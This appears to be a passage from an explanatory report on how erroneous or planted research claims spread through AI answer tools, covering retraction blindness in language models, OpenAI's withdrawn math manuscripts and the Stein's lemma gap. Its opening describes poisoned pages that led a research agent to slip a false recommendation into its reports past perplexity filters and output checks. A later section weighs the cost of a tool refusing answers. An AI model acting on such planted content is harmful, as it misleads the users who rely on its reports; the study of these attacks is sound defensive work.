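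Filters that look at the text itself did badly in the same tests. One kind looks for unnatural text by measuring perplexity, or how improbable a passage is according to a language model. An AI model had written the planted passages, so they were fluent, and the filter was more likely to flag what ordinary users had written. Checks on the finished reports also failed, because the agent had worked the false recommendation into an otherwise normal answer. An honest but wrong research note would be at least as hard to catch by its style.

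To treat copies as one source, software can cut each page into overlapping runs of, say, five words and measure how many runs two pages share. This finds lightly edited copies but misses a page that an AI has completely reworded. To catch that page, the software has to follow links or compare unusual details. The method can also wrongly merge two separate proofs of one theorem, since both will state the theorem in nearly the same words.

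Merging copies would make the count of sources accurate, but it might not prevent many wrong answers. Among runs that retrieved an altered page, the invented name appeared in 38–51 percent of reports when Zhang and colleagues altered one page, and the share rose only to 42–62 percent when they altered several.

### Asking a chatbot whether a paper is retracted

Language models often fail to recognize that a paper has been retracted, even though a retraction is the clearest warning a paper can carry. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 articles whose retractions had attracted wide attention.

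| Model | Retracted articles it described as not retracted |
|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 72B | 88% |

Even when a model correctly identified an article as retracted, the reason it gave was often wrong, even when it was detailed. False claims of retraction were rare. Among 34,070 unretracted articles, Thelwall found 28 such claims when the input was the title and abstract, and 55 when it was the full text.

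False alarms are rare, but so are retracted papers, so most of a model's warnings could still be wrong. Suppose that 0.2 percent of papers are retracted, about the ratio of retractions to new papers in 2022, and that a model recognises 18 percent of them and raises false alarms at the lower of Thelwall's two rates. Among 100,000 papers, it would correctly flag 36 of the 200 retracted ones and wrongly flag about 82 others, so fewer than a third of its warnings would be right. Its "not retracted" answers would also be of little use, because the chance that a paper is retracted would fall only from 0.20 percent to 0.16 percent after such an answer.

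These are open models running offline, whereas newer chatbots can search the web. Thelwall concludes that models need to be allowed to check online and then do it. Instead of relying on the model to check, a builder can use ordinary software to look up the DOI of every retrieved paper in a retraction database and remove any retracted paper, or attach the retraction notice to the passage, before passing the results to the model. The lookup should happen each time the tool answers, because a paper may have been retracted since a crawler copied it.

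This would have kept the *Cureus* article out of AI answers, but only from 30 March 2026, when the journal retracted it. It would not help with an error that nobody has found or a wrong note that has no DOI.

### When declining is worth it

The safest tool would refuse to answer whenever its only source was an unchecked note, but it would also withhold right answers. How many depends on how often such notes are wrong. In the earlier example of rare questions, where the tool relied on a note 80 times in 100 and 30 percent of the notes were wrong, refusing would prevent 19 wrong answers and lose 56 right ones. Refusing makes sense only if one wrong answer does more harm than three right answers do good, which is plausible for a drug dose but doubtful for a constant in optimisation theory.

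If checking had reduced the share of wrong notes to 3 percent, refusing to answer would prevent about 2 wrong answers and lose 78 right ones, or roughly 40 right answers lost for each error avoided. So a tool should answer from an audited batch of machine-written notes with a known error rate in many cases where it should not answer from an unaudited one. Builders need audit results to set the threshold properly, but publishers have rarely provided them so far.

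A tool can also answer by reporting where the claim comes from, such as "One note, which no person has checked, gives bounds for 269 problems." This sentence is true even if the bounds are wrong, and it lets the tool include unchecked claims, though some readers will miss the warning in the middle. To write it, the tool needs the note's review status. Search snippets often leave out a page's warning, so the builder should supply each passage with its version, the checks it has had and whether it has been withdrawn.

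### OpenAI's withdrawals of 7 October

Tools can pass on a correction only if a publisher issues one. A publisher who learns of an error in a set of related results has to do more than fix the page where it appeared:

1. Find the first statement that the error breaks.
2. List every result that uses this statement, directly or through another result.
3. Mark all of them as unconfirmed at once.
4. Repair what can be repaired and withdraw the rest.
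5. Post the reason, the date and the affected version at the old address.
6. Look for the same fault elsewhere, and tell people who have used the results.

The day after it released its 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of one sign error, a plus in place of a minus or the reverse. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript. The other two used a construction that depended on that argument, though nobody had reported a separate mistake in either. One of the three concerned Weil classes, a subject in algebraic geometry close to that of Terasoma's withdrawn preprint.

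OpenAI could withdraw all three papers together because it knew which manuscripts used the construction. Otherwise, someone would have had to search the other 721 for it, or the two dependent papers would have stayed online with no visible error. According to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), each withdrawn paper came with an explanation of the gap. A mathematician who wants to repair the argument knows where to begin, and one who relied on it can check whether the gap affects their own work.

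Other papers in the release also depend on one another. One is a 62-page paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that this paper depends on two other new results from the release, neither of them confirmed. The file for one of those results is dated 7 October, a day later than the Hilbert paper. A list of dependencies should therefore give the version of each paper as well as its title, so that readers can tell whether a result relies on a statement as it was before or after a change.

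The list also needs to show how each paper uses the ones it cites. Four papers in the release cite the proof about the zeros of the zeta function. If a fault turned up in that proof, a paper that relies on the theorem would lose that support, one that borrows the method might have the same fault, and one that mentions the proof only as background would be unaffected.

OpenAI keeps a public change log in the same GitHub repository as the manuscripts, so outsiders can count the corrections. Besides the three withdrawals, it had revised 14 manuscripts within days. Not all of these had a broken proof. 金融界 lists repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and dependencies, and one outdated citation. A repaired proof leaves the theorem as it was, but a corrected statement is more serious, because anyone who has already used the result needs to recheck everything that relied on the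 old wording.

The catalogue listed 719 manuscripts on 18 October, which suggests that OpenAI had withdrawn no more by then, unless it had also added some. The 17 corrected or withdrawn manuscripts are 2.4 percent of the 722. This figure covers only faults found in less than two weeks, so it is not an error rate.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws a paper when it can't be repaired, according to 金融界. This is a good rule for manuscripts, but the theorems in a withdrawn paper are accurately described as "unproved" rather than "false".

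### Why the error outlives its correction

A correction on the original page doesn't reach the other places where the claim already is.

| Where the error remains | What removes it |
|---|---|
| Another site's copy | The owner edits or deletes the page |
| A search index | The crawler visits the corrected page again |
| A stored AI answer | The answer expires, or the company deletes it |
| A trained model | The developer trains it again on better data |
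| A paper that cites the result | Its authors or the journal publish a correction |
| A downloaded PDF | Nothing, unless the owner looks for a newer version |

Most corrections depend on people who have no reason to act. People who run sites of scraped articles won't check whether their sources have changed, and few news outlets run a second story when a count is revised from 269 to 203. Ray deleted her invented article, but the copies stayed up.

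In the earlier example, where one error and its four copies were among 54 pages, a summary had about a 40 percent chance of using a wrong page. If the author corrects the original but the four copies stay unchanged, the chance falls only to 33 percent. Correcting the original helps more if the copies link to it and the answer tool follows the links.

Linking to papers at their source instead of copying them limits the problem. The catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* lists 103 sets of results, with 188 papers, as they stood on 7 October, and marks those that have a Lean formalisation. Its titles link to OpenAI's own files. But the descriptions and Lean badges are a snapshot from the day of the withdrawals, so a badge could remain after the theorem it describes has changed.

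A trained model is harder to update than a web page. Models may learn a paper's claims from its text and from everyone who cited it, while the retraction appears in one short notice. Thelwall's results are consistent with this explanation, but the study didn't test it. A model can correct for what it learned only if it looks the paper up instead of answering from memory.

Citations add a further delay because retracting a paper does not correct the papers that cite it. References to papers that never existed are even harder to correct because there is no author to contact and no page on which to put a notice, so someone has to fix every citing paper separately. In the *Lancet* audit, publishers had responded to hardly any such cases.

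### A gap that lasted twelve years

Errors in human mathematics can survive for years even under the best conditions. In 2010, Fernando Brandão and Martin Plenio published a proof of the generalised quantum Stein's lemma in *Communications in Mathematical Physics*. The lemma is about telling quantum states apart. Suppose a physicist has *n* copies of a system and wants to know whether the copies are in a particular state or in one of a set of alternatives. With the best measurement, the chance of mistaking an alternative for the particular state shrinks exponentially with *n*, roughly as 2^(−*nD*). The lemma gives the value of *D*, a measure of how far the state is from the nearest alternative, averaged over many copies.

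The proof must show both that no measurement can do better than this rate and that some measurement achieves it. Physicists used the result to argue that, under suitably relaxed rules, entanglement and other quantum resources can be converted from one form to another and back without loss, much like the reversible changes that entropy governs in thermodynamics.

The gap came to light because a 2021 preprint applied the method to a related problem, and a reader found a mistake in one of the preprint's lemmas. The same mistake was in Lemma III.9 of the 2010 paper. *On a gap in the proof of the generalised quantum Stein's lemma* (Berta, Brandão and colleagues, 2022) explained it twelve years after the original publication. Its authors included Brandão and Plenio, as well as Gilad Gour, who had built on the lemma with Brandão.

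For most of that time, every signal an answer tool might use suggested that the flawed proof was correct. It had appeared in a respected journal, its authors were experts, and other published work relied on it. Giving more weight to peer-reviewed sources would have raised a tool's confidence in the proof.

Berta and colleagues went through the later literature by hand and sorted out which results still stood. A list of dependencies would have made this easier.

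| Result | Status after the gap |
|---|---|
| No measurement can beat the rate | Unaffected |
| Some measurement achieves the rate | No longer proved |
| Entanglement can be converted reversibly | No longer proved; a weaker version recovered under extra restrictions |
| Quantum coherence, another resource, can be converted reversibly | Proved again by another route |
| Squashed entanglement, a measure of entanglement, is zero only when there is none | First proof repaired |
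| Entanglement conversion is irreversible when operations may create no entanglement at all | Never depended on the lemma |

A hasty correction could easily have rejected the proof in the last row along with the others, because it belongs to the same subject. The researchers who wrote the squashed entanglement proof had also found a way to repair it independently.

Berta and colleagues could neither close the gap in general nor show that the lemma was false, so its correct status was "open" for more than two years. In August 2024, two new proofs showed that the lemma is true. Masahito Hayashi and Hayata Yamasaki published one in *Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma and Second Law of Quantum Resource Theories* (2024), and Ludovico Lami, who had co-written the paper on the gap, published the other in *A solution of the generalised quantum Stein's lemma* (2024).

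Fifteen years after the lemma first appeared in the literature, Meiburg, Lessa and Soldati (2025) checked Hayashi and Yamasaki's proof by computer in *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean*. To write the proof in Lean, they had to fix several minor imprecisions and define a quantum resource theory more exactly, but they found nothing that invalidated the argument.

The corrections are scattered, however. *A Generalized Stein Lemma for Quantum Channels* (2026) cites an account of the gap in *Quantum* and two new proofs, one in *Nature Physics* and the other in an IEEE journal. Someone who opens only the 2010 paper could still use Lemma III.9, unless the page links to the later papers.
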